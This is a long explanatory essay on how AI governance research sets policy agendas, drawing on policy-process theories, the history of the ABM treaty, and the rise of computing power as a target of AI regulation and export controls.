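# Agenda-setting and the slow spread of ideas as an impact of AI governance research

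## What does it mean for research to set an agenda?

AI governance covers the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and research on what they should be. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the field's purpose as helping "the world choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future". Research in the field can affect policy in two different ways.

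Suppose a legislature is debating a bill that requires AI developers to run a safety test once a year. A think tank sends the committee's staff a brief pointing out that a developer may release several models in a year. The staff change the clause to require a test before each release. Anyone can check the brief's influence by comparing it with the two drafts of the bill.

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on how far an AI model's abilities depend on the computing power spent on building it, and no official acts on it. Colleagues cite the paper, one of them takes a job in a ministry, and journalists pick up the vocabulary. Six years later, officials drafting a new rule ask every developer for the first time how much computing power it used. Most of them have never heard of the paper. If the paper influenced them, it affected which question they asked, not the answer they reached, and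 nobody can prove that influence by comparing two drafts of the rule.

### Agendas and frames

The political scientist John Kingdon defines an agenda as "the list of subjects or problems" to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time (quoted in the textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). Agenda-setting is influence over which problems decision-makers take seriously and which options they seriously consider, as distinct from influence over which option they then choose. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) calls agenda-setting "deciding what to decide" and argues that it matters because a government cannot make policy on something it is not attending to, and political institutions can attend to only a few things at once.

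Wolfe and her co-authors also separate the policy agenda (what people with the power to make binding decisions attend to) from the public agenda (what ordinary people think is important). For AI, the policy agenda does not always follow the public one. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a 2024 study by Schiff of whether public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress. It did for AI in general and for AI's economic side, but not for AI's ethics, even though policymakers were paying increasing attention to ethics. Something other than the public's posts was probably drawing their attention to it. Experts, companies or congressional staff may have done so, but the finding does not show that any of them did.

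Getting an idea onto the agenda also doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. Signé treats adoption as a separate stage, where many ideas that officials once took seriously fail. A researcher can therefore succeed completely at agenda-setting and see no law passed, or see one passed that she thinks is a mistake.

Framing is presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. In the definition this literature relies on, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what would fix it. Entman's example was American news during the cold war, in which journalists presented a foreign civil war as a problem, attributed it to communist rebels, condemned their aggression and commended American support for the other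 side.

The same four parts appear in arguments about AI. Suppose a company has released a model more capable than any before it. Two officials could agree on every fact about the model and still write different bills because they frame AI differently. An official who frames AI as a safety problem might argue that the system could do serious harm, that the developer released it faster than anyone could test it, that it was wrong to gamble with other people's safety, and that tests should be compulsory. Her colleague, who frames AI as a competition between countries, might argue that a rival could close the country's lead, that slow investment at home is the cause for worry, that delay is irresponsible, and that the country needs more data centres and tighter export controls.

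Entman's evidence for the strength of framing came from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told subjects that a disease would probably kill 600 people and offered two programmes, one certain to save 200 and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72 percent. When other subjects read that it meant 400 deaths, which is the same outcome, 22 percent chose it. The effect was large, but the subjects had only a few sentences to go on and nobody arguing the other side, whereas officials usually hear several frames at once. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced readers, and the same caution applies to finding a researcher's phrase in a government document.

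A single word can also frame an issue. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, another review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It also cites work showing that the choice of definition matters. One group of researchers found that the definition of "AI research" affects the measures analysts use to judge which country is ahead. Another found that policymakers lean towards definitions of AI based on human-like performance, while AI researchers prefer definitions based on technical function, and suggested that this may tilt policymakers towards thinking about future threats.

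### Three uses of research

Scholars who study how officials use research mostly work from a typology by the sociologist Carol Weiss. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes the typology and later additions to it. Three of the categories are relevant here.

- **Instrumental use:** a decision-maker applies a particular finding to a particular decision. The brief that changed the clause is a case of this.
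- **Conceptual use:** research changes how decision-makers understand an issue, with no single decision to point to. The paper on computing power is a case of this.
- **Symbolic use:** a decision-maker cites research to justify a decision already made.

Agenda-setting by research is mostly conceptual use, seen from the side of the researcher.

Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, distinguishes two forms of symbolic use: citing research to look like a sound, rational decision-maker (legitimising) and citing it to support a particular position (substantiating). Either can mislead an observer. A minister who has decided to set up an AI testing institute for diplomatic reasons will very likely quote a paper on dangerous AI at the launch, and someone reading the transcript couldn't tell whether the paper had persuaded the minister.

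The categories also overlap. *Reframing knowledge translation for health policy in Kenya* reports that officials used an analysis of the health workforce to work out where they stood, where they wanted to go and what it would take to get there. The study classes this as instrumental use. But one policymaker said the analysis had shown that the goal could not be reached without a policy, and research that convinces a ministry it needs a policy at all is surely close to agenda-setting. The National Research Council acknowledges that the boundaries blur, that outsiders cannot know what officials were thinking, and that officials themselves probably cannot sharply distinguish their own uses of research.

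The Council considers clear cases of instrumental use, such as the formula that turns American census results into seats in Congress, to be exceptions. It estimates that evidence-based programmes took less than 0.2 percent of American non-military discretionary spending in 2011 (about $1.2 billion out of $670 billion). That figure counts only programmes whose funding depended on demonstrated effectiveness, so it leaves out many smaller ways in which a study can alter a decision. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three uses played a significant role at the same time. The Council doubts whether officials can tell the uses apart, so the survey is better evidence that research gets used than of how it gets used.

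### Some terms from AI policy

Four technical terms recur in the ideas that AI governance researchers have tried to move into policy.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it performs well on its training data. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For language models of the usual design there is a handy approximation:

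training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model in the example falls below it, but would exceed it with twice the training data. Regulators like such thresholds because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. However, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the American export controls of the 1990s on "high-performance computers", which began with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed rather than a total like training compute.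 Chips improved so quickly that the government had to update the limit six times within a decade.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many definitions have added a potential for dangerous capabilities or a compute threshold. These additions matter because if "frontier" only means "among the best", a model leaves the category once enough better ones appear, even though its capabilities haven't changed, whereas under a fixed compute threshold it stays in.

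A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and score the results, sometimes after switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Success shows the model has the ability under the test conditions, but failure is weaker evidence because someone with better tools or more patience might get the same model to succeed.

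### Who produces the research

University centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, do some AI governance research. So do think tanks such as RAND and Brookings, which publish on AI among many other subjects, and specialised non-profits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Law & AI. The large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) employ their own policy teams. People often move between these places. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the University of Oxford and later became an independent non-profit, and its founder, Allan Dafoe, went on to Google DeepMind.

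This makes credit hard to assign. Signé notes that analysts and academics tend to be "hidden" participants in policymaking, while lobbyists and advocates are visible. He also cites Khanal and colleagues, who argue that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" that can push one issue ahead of another, present their own platforms as the solution, and fund both lobbying and research. When a university centre and a company have both promoted an idea, its appearance in a law does not show whose influence put it there.

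*Advanced AI Governance* sorts the field's output into work that clarifies problems, work that identifies options, and work that recommends particular policies. It finds that the literature on the nature of the problem is more organised than the literature on concrete proposals. A legislator can copy a proposal into a bill but can't do the same with a forecast of AI progress or a history of nuclear arms control, so a good part of the field's output can influence policy only conceptually. Much of the work is also unpublished. The review estimates that it captures at best 70 percent of the research on many of its questions, so a count of citations would start from an incomplete list.

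### Dafoe's theory of impact

In *AI Governance*, an essay written while he was still running the Oxford centre, Dafoe (2020) explains how the field could expect to do good. He starts from a two-stage "asset-decision model", in which research creates assets that help people make good decisions about AI. He expects that people will at some point face consequential decisions, and that they may include chief executives, generals, diplomats, activists or AI researchers. His list of assets includes technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get advisers a hearing.

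Dafoe calls the narrow version of this the product model, on which the value of research lies mainly in "producing written answers" to specific important questions. Vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic fits it well, since everyone knew what the product was and what it was for. He thinks the model is popular partly because researchers applying for grants have to describe concretely what their work will produce, and because their careers depend on publications.

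Dafoe thought the product model, which values research for its written product, much too narrow for AI governance. He guessed that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of research comes from other assets. In what he calls the field-building model, research brings people with varied expertise to the subject and makes those already there more competent. It also gives thoughtful people intellectual authority, enlarges the network, and helps the field find, train and place junior researchers.

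His argument for it is based on how little anyone can know in advance. One example is the international control of AI, which he regards as one of the field's most important problems. Nobody knows which governments will matter, what the risks will look like or where the points of control will be, so he predicts that any blueprint written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". But trying to write one still produces people who understand the problem and can make a better plan when the time comes.

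The figure of 80 percent deserves some caution. It is Dafoe's personal estimate, with no calculation behind it, and he headed a research centre that stood to benefit if funders believed it. He also says in a footnote that the product model becomes more appropriate as problems become clearer and more urgent and require a written solution, with the drafting of a constitution for a major new institution as the extreme case. Governments have since begun to write laws on advanced AI, so by his reasoning the share for written products should have risen.

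The field-building model is also very hard to refute. Almost any study leaves its author a little more expert, so a funder could defend almost any grant on those grounds. Dafoe partly answers this by suggesting that it may still be best to emphasise good research products, much as governments award grants for basic science on merit while justifying the spending by its side benefits. That keeps a standard for the quality of the work, but it does not show whether the side benefits ever arrived.

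Field-building and agenda-setting overlap but are not the same. A shared perception of risks is effectively an agenda-setting asset, but a well-trained adviser may spend her career on instrumental work, such as fixing clauses. A paper can train its author without changing anyone's mind, and a paper by an outsider to the field can change the minds of many officials in a ministry. Dafoe's 80 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much of the field's value comes from setting agendas, and he gives no separate figure for that.

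The essay contains a good example of slow influence. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their geopolitical consequences. Dafoe credits him with helping others, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, to foresee that avoiding a catastrophic arms race would require global control of nuclear weapons. Governments took up international control three decades later, and the outcome depended on American and Soviet bargaining, espionage, and the quirks of a few individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. It was almost defeated by opposition from General Leslie Groves, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and advocated for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that a field needs experts who already have trusted access when governments take up an issue. The case also shows that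 an idea can reach the agenda of the great powers without being adopted.

Any claim about agenda-setting raises two questions. The first is how anyone could detect the influence. Szilard might have worked out the danger without Wells, and we have no way to check. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018), a review of 144 studies that tried to trace links between health research and policy, describes the same problem. Researchers can follow a study forwards or a policy backwards, but they have no control case to show what would have happened otherwise. The second question is how much the influence is worth. If officials would have asked about computing power two years later anyway, the paper that prompted them brought their question forward by two years. Its value then depends on what was gained in that time and whether it was the right question to ask.

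## How do ideas pass from research into policy, and why does it take so long?

The route an idea takes from a paper to a government affects both how researchers can detect slow influence and how many years of change they should credit to it. Social scientists have described several of these routes since the 1970s. They based most of their theories on American cases outside AI, including mental health services, health insurance and nuclear weapons.

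### Knowledge creep and decision accretion

Carol Weiss argued in a 1977 article that most use of research is conceptual and builds up gradually from many studies. She called this the "enlightenment function" of research. Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, quotes the article's main claim that officials use research less to arrive at solutions than "to orient themselves to problems".

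Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports on interviews with 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies. The interviewers asked whether the officials consciously used social science research when making decisions at work. Eleven percent said they never did. Another 22 percent said they did not use it consciously but had a sense that it entered their thinking. Ten percent said they used it but could not describe how, and half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7 percent could say fairly concretely how they had applied research, even though the interviewers pressed them to a point Weiss calls "verging on nagging". One of the few clear answers came from a federal official whose institute had shifted its emphasis to out-patient treatment after data showed that it suited most alcoholics.

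Most of the others described what Weiss calls "knowledge creep". An official reads a study or hears about it at a conference. She interprets it in light of what she already knows and mixes it with what she has picked up from colleagues, television and her own experience. After a while she forgets where it came from. When she has to deal with a problem, she draws on the mixture. One official said he would read everything, listen to people, and then "throw it all up in the air, and see what makes sense". When asked to name a single study that had been useful, 72 percent offered something, but only 39 percent could give a full reference, and Weiss thought some had just taken a title off the bookshelf.

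The word "decision" caused as much trouble as the word "consciously". The people interviewed had titles like bureau chief and deputy director, but many did not believe they decided anything. Federal officials said Congress made the real decisions. State officials said they only passed money along under federal rules, and local directors said the rules left them no room to decide. Officials at the top felt they were approving what the offices below had already settled.

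Weiss argues that many policies come about without anyone choosing them, through what she calls "decision accretion". In one of her examples, a local programme calls a federal agency to ask what to do when it has more applicants than places. A staff member improvises an answer. Programmes in three more cities call in the next few weeks, the staff repeat the advice, and the agency now has a policy. Research could influence that policy only through what the staff member already knew. This is one reason why research is slow to influence policy, since someone has to know a finding before the question comes up, and also why its influence leaves so little trace.

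Seventy-nine percent of officials said they sometimes looked for research. They did so mostly when their agency was entering a new field, when a mistake would be expensive, when another body had asked them for advice, or when they expected a challenge and wanted support. One official who prepared testimony for Congress said that was the only time he gave "a damn about references".

The interviews show that officials believed research had affected them, but not that it actually had. Weiss herself was suspicious of how positive the answers were, but accepted them because the detailed descriptions seemed credible. Her subjects worked in a profession where people read research to keep up their expertise. A legislator or a trade negotiator would probably absorb less.

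Nothing in this process checks the quality of the ideas. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Weiss warned that partial, oversimplified and outdated findings reach officials in the same way as good ones, and that the result can be "endarkenment". An official can ask someone to review a study before she applies it to a decision, but she can't do this for a belief whose source she has forgotten. For example, an adviser on AI might believe for years that larger models are more dangerous, having forgotten that the paper she read covered only one family of models trained in one way.

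### Streams and windows

Weiss's account explains how an idea gets into officials' heads, but not why a government that has ignored it for years suddenly acts on it. John Kingdon studied that question for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government who worked on health and transport, and compiled 23 case studies. Because he did interviews every year from 1976 to 1979, he could watch subjects rise and fall on the agenda instead of relying on people's memories.

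Kingdon describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes make officials notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. The politics stream contains elections, changes in the national mood and campaigns by interest groups. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as a way to explain policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Under those conditions, somebody has to connect a solution to the problem.

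Most researchers work in the policy stream, where ideas move slowly. Kingdon compares it to a primeval soup in which ideas float around, collide and combine. Advocates of a proposal publish papers, testify at hearings, give the same talk at one conference after another, and get a friendly legislator to introduce a bill with no chance of passing. He calls this "softening up". Specialists who at first found the proposal absurd gradually get used to it. The ideas that survive are mostly those that look technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, and seem likely to be affordable and acceptable to the public. *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a guide for people who evaluate advocacy, adds that competing proposals can be attached to the same problem, so getting one onto officials' short list takes time and many tactics.

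A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change makes officials want a solution quickly. Kingdon's cases include the health maintenance organisation. Prepaid group practice, in which patients pay a fixed sum in advance for their care, had existed in the United States for decades. Early in 1970 the Nixon administration was worried about the rising cost of government health insurance and wanted a health initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a physician who favoured prepaid care, proposed it to officials under the new name "health maintenance organisation". Nixon endorsed the idea about a year later, and Congress passed a law at the end of 1973, almost three years after his endorsement.

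Kingdon also found that the president, his appointees and prominent members of Congress had the most influence on which subjects the government took up. Academics, career officials and congressional staff had more influence on which alternatives it considered. Both count as agenda-setting here, but if AI resembles health and transport, researchers should have had more effect on what an AI law contains than on whether a government wanted one.

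### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues for much longer than Kingdon did. They found that policy hardly changed for long periods, then changed a lot in short bursts. In the quiet periods, a small group of officials, legislators and firms controls an issue, and a favourable public image gives outsiders no reason to interfere.

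Civilian nuclear power is their best-known case. In the 1950s Americans associated it with progress and cheap electricity, and two friendly bodies, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, controlled almost all nuclear policy. Later some nuclear experts questioned its safety. Local opponents raised those doubts in licensing hearings and in court, and other congressional committees held their own hearings. Each new venue gave critics another audience, and the bad publicity gave more institutions a reason to claim a role. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years.

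Baumgartner and Jones coded the tone of magazine articles about nuclear power over several decades and found that coverage had turned negative years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which anyone recalling the story from memory would probably have blamed for the change. Construction costs had also risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so the change of image can't explain the industry's whole collapse. But the case suggests that a finding can go unused for a long time and then matter a great deal once an institution outside the original circle is ready to consider it.

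Paul Sabatier, in the 1988 paper that set out his advocacy coalition framework, proposed that scholars watch for a decade or more before concluding that research had no effect. He drew partly on Weiss's argument that if research mainly alters officials' perspectives, a study of one decision will miss most of its influence. He also wanted enough time for a government to adopt a policy, carry it out and revise it, because early judgements of success and failure often turn out to be wrong. The decade is a recommended length of study, not an estimate of how long an idea takes to influence policy.

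In Sabatier's framework, an advocacy coalition is a group of officials, legislators, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who share basic beliefs and coordinate their work over years. Sabatier expected evidence to change their views on details, such as how strict a limit should be, but very rarely on fundamentals. He thought the core of a government's policy would usually change only after an outside shock, such as an election or an economic crisis, put a different coalition in charge.

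### From American strategists to the ABM treaty

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler traces one idea from the people who conceived it to an international treaty. He credits an American "epistemic community", by which he means a network of recognised experts on a subject who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

Their idea was nuclear arms control, which aimed to make deterrence stable rather than to get rid of the weapons, as campaigners for disarmament wanted. If each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, neither would gain by striking first. This led the arms controllers to the strange conclusion that two enemies would be safer if they agreed to remain vulnerable. Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) that protected a country's cities would also protect it from retaliation, so it might be tempted to attack,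 and its rival would build more missiles in response.

The idea came from several places in the 1950s. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter led studies of how exposed American bombers, and later missiles, were to a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to analyse the interests that enemies share. Many physicists came to the subject through government advisory work, as did Jerome Wiesner of MIT, an engineer by training, who directed the staff of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of American defences. Wiesner later wrote that the study's conclusions had convinced him that protecting the American people in a global nuclear war was not feasible.

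In late 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. According to an account Adler cites, the Westerners often expected to convince the other side by logical argument. They failed, and the conference ended without an agreement. In 1960 a summer study in Massachusetts brought many of the American strategists and scientists together, and in 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which became one of the field's standard texts.

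By then John F. Kennedy had won the presidency, and people who held these ideas moved into government. Wiesner became the president's science adviser. William Foster, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, became the first director of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor and friend of Schelling, went to the Pentagon, and Halperin joined him there a few years later. They had many opponents. Adler reports that most senior officers thought the theories "odd", because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even target Soviet forces.

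Persuading the Soviet Union took longer. Scientists from both countries had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, where they could talk without committing their governments. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara presented the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin rejected it and said that defence was moral and attack immoral. A year later Moscow agreed to negotiate, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks, which opened in November 1969 under President Nixon. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. The treaty came about twelve years after the summer study and eighteen after the first of the RAND studies.

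Adler argues that the American government chose a theory developed at home as the basis for its negotiating position, and that the theory then spread to the Soviet side. Structural realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power, can account for the agreement without the experts' ideas. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the American arsenal, and both governments faced huge bills for defences that might not have worked. These pressures could well have led to some kind of limit. They explain less well why the strictest limit fell on defences, which Kosygin had recently called moral, although Soviet leaders may also have feared that the Americans would win a race to build them. The experts probably had more influence on the form of the agreement than on whether there was one. Some of Adler's evidence also comes from participants, including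 Schelling, and people tend to remember their own ideas as important.

The case has attracted readers interested in AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, is also titled *The emergence of cooperation* and recommends Adler's article as evidence that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions. A commenter there had already used Adler's work to draw lessons for military AI. The article is good evidence that such influence is possible, but it can't show how common it is, because Adler chose a case in which the idea succeeded.

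### Four sources of delay

The history of the ABM treaty contains four kinds of delay.

- **Learning:** officers who found the theory odd, and a Soviet premier who found it immoral, needed time to understand it and consider it.
- **Staff turnover:** the strategists had few senior posts until the election of 1960 emptied a large number of them at once.
- **Waiting for a window:** the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the change of president that followed cost about fifteen months.
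- **Drafting:** the negotiations themselves took two and a half years, and legislation often takes as long.

The surge of attention to AI in 2023 shortened some of these delays much more than others. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing powerful AI models. Two weeks later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By early November President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and the British government had hosted an international summit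 on AI safety.

Once the policy window opened, governments went from a product release to formal action in less than a year. It is hard to say how much the open letters contributed, because officials would have been paying attention anyway. ChatGPT already had millions of users, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the first letter. No government imposed the pause, but the letter may still have influenced the agenda by helping to make extreme risks a respectable subject for officials to discuss.

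Learning also sped up, though probably by less. AI in 2023 met two of the conditions under which the officials Weiss studied looked for research: it was new to most officials, and mistakes could have serious consequences. But officials could only read what already existed, and someone with a week to prepare a minister will use whatever summary is easiest to find, so the surge also sped up the spread of bad ideas.

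Governments created new posts instead of waiting for existing staff to leave. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it in June, and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies.

Drafting hardly became faster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. Legislators added rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The US Congress held many hearings in 2023 but passed no comprehensive law on advanced AI that year or the next. The quickest results came from measures that bypassed the legislature, but a later government can reverse these just as quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January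 2025.

### Telling the theories apart

These accounts are partly compatible. An idea can spread slowly through a ministry for ten years before a policy window opens. But the accounts differ in what a historian should expect to find in the records and in what researchers should do.

If ideas enter policy mainly through knowledge creep, a new concept should appear gradually in guidance notes, budget papers and job descriptions, with no jump around any particular event. Kingdon's theory implies that there would be a jump, and that the proposals officials take up during a window were already circulating among specialists. A historian could check the second prediction by finding the earliest publication of each measure in an executive order. If specialists had discussed the measures for years, that would support Kingdon's account of softening up. If people came up with most of them only after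 the surge in attention began, earlier research could have helped only by training the people who wrote them or shaping how they saw the problem.

Baumgartner and Jones would expect an issue's image and venue to change before policy shifts, with press coverage taking on a different tone and committees that had never dealt with the issue starting to hold hearings on it. Kingdon's theory doesn't require a new venue, because an election can open a window for a proposal in the same committee that has blocked it for years.

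Weiss and Sabatier differ most over whether officials change their minds. Weiss thought officials gradually revise their picture of the world as they read. Sabatier expected them to revise the details but keep their fundamental beliefs, so large changes would come mainly when other people take over. The arms controllers' move into government in 1961 fits Sabatier better, since the new administration brought in people who already held the theory. Soviet acceptance of limits on defence looks more like a change of mind, because the leadership that rejected McNamara's argument in 1967 was still in power in 1972. But American missiles may have influenced that leadership more than American arguments did.

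A funder who thinks ideas spread by persuading officials should pay for papers and briefings, while one who thinks they spread as new officials replace old ones should pay to train people and help them into government, which is close to Dafoe's field-building model. To find out which is right for AI, someone would have to interview the same officials every few years and record what they believe and who has left. The interviews would have to start before the policy changes, as Kingdon's did, because Weiss found that officials questioned afterwards often can't say where an idea came from.

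## How did computing power become an object of AI policy?

In 2016 a White House report on the future of AI mentioned powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. In 2023 another administration ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Between those years, researchers argued that governments could steer AI through its hardware, so the case looks like a success for agenda-setting. Nearly every paper and rule is dated, so readers can check which came first and, in a few places, see who carried an idea from one to the next.

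### Two publications from 2018

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018), formerly Google's global policy lead on AI, criticized the White House report and others like it for treating computing power, or compute, as only a trigger for progress. He argued that national policy depends on "what can be practically controlled by a state", and that most of AI cannot be controlled this way because researchers publish their methods openly, anyone can download the software, and more people learn to use it every year. Chips are easier to control because they come from a few companies with large factories that cannot move. In late 2017, Nvidia had 72.8 percent of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, had 59 percent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in 2016.

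Hwang called hardware a "tangible point of control". He expected governments to use it through export controls, trade policy, subsidies and technical standards. He did not propose a limit on the compute used for a single model. He warned that hardware might not remain a useful point of control, since researchers were looking for methods that needed less computing power.

Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The post called algorithms and data difficult to track but compute "unusually quantifiable", and its appendix illustrated this with AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the boom in 2012. AlexNet had trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The analysts multiplied the cards' speed by the training time, assuming that the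 cards used a third of their capacity, and then made a second estimate by counting the operations in the network. Both methods gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. An outsider could therefore measure an input to AI progress from the published paper alone, at least to within a factor of two or three.

OpenAI did not ask for regulation either. In a later addendum, it recommended more government funding for academic AI research because universities could no longer afford some experiments. A footnote mentions that OpenAI had already said this in testimony to Congress. Congress therefore heard about compute directly from people who had measured it, but as a reason to fund universities.

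Readers disagreed about what the trend meant. Many took it as a sign that very capable systems would arrive soon, but Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out in December 2018 that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If progress needs ten times more computing power every year, it will slow down when budgets run out. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, later used a larger data set in which compute doubled about every six months rather than every 3.4, so it grew about fourfold a year instead of more than tenfold. By then researchers and officials had taken up the idea that compute was worth measuring, which did not depend on the exact growth rate.

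The links between these publications and later research are easy to document. Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang as one of the first to highlight the role of compute in AI governance. Girish Sastry had also worked on the 2018 analysis, according to the reading list for *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with one of his co-authors. But these links are between researchers, and don't show whether anyone in government read the publications.

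### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere. They argue that compute matters because the performance of AI models improves smoothly and predictably as developers train them with more of it. They then offer four reasons why governments can control it.

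Large amounts of compute are *detectable*. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Eight of these chips draw about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it fills a building that needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is *excludable*, because whoever has a chip can keep everybody else from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. Very few companies design the chips, manufacture them or build the lithography machines that print their circuits, so a government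 with power over one of these companies can affect buyers all over the world.

Each property has limits. A state could hide a data centre underground, and an inspector who finds one still doesn't know whether its chips are training a model or serving web pages. Specialised models can be dangerous without much compute. The biggest limit is that all four properties belong to the hardware, not the finished model. If a thief copies a trained model's parameters, the copy is as hard to recall as any other file. Compute therefore gives a government much more leverage before and during training than afterwards.

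Researchers who agree on the properties of compute can also disagree about what kind of problem it is. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, describe the same concentrated supply chain as "profoundly monopolized". They wrote for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, and they treat the concentration as the problem. Sastry and his co-authors see it mostly as an advantage, although they list the centralisation of power among the risks of using it.

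The 2024 paper appeared on 14 February, sixteen months after the United States restricted chip sales to China and more than three months after President Biden's executive order on AI, so it can't have caused either. It makes no such claim and cites both measures as evidence that compute governance is "already happening". The paper grouped chip subsidies, export controls and reporting rules under one name and gave reasons for treating them together. Any influence it had on policy would be in decisions made after early 2024.

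### From Georgetown to the October 2022 controls

Researchers concerned with national security reached government sooner. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019. In 2020 its researchers Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published a long explanation of AI chips and why they matter, and Ben Buchanan described data, algorithms and compute as an "AI triad", a phrase Sastry and his co-authors borrow. Researchers interested in the long-term risks of AI were reading this work. *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim's 2021 series of posts, recommends Khan's paper and also cites OpenAI's trend. Heim then became one of the main authors on compute thresholds.

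After Biden took office, Khan and Buchanan moved to the White House, as did CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and a senior fellow, Tarun Chhabra. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and that it would normally refuse one. It also restricted the machines and software China would need to make such chips itself.

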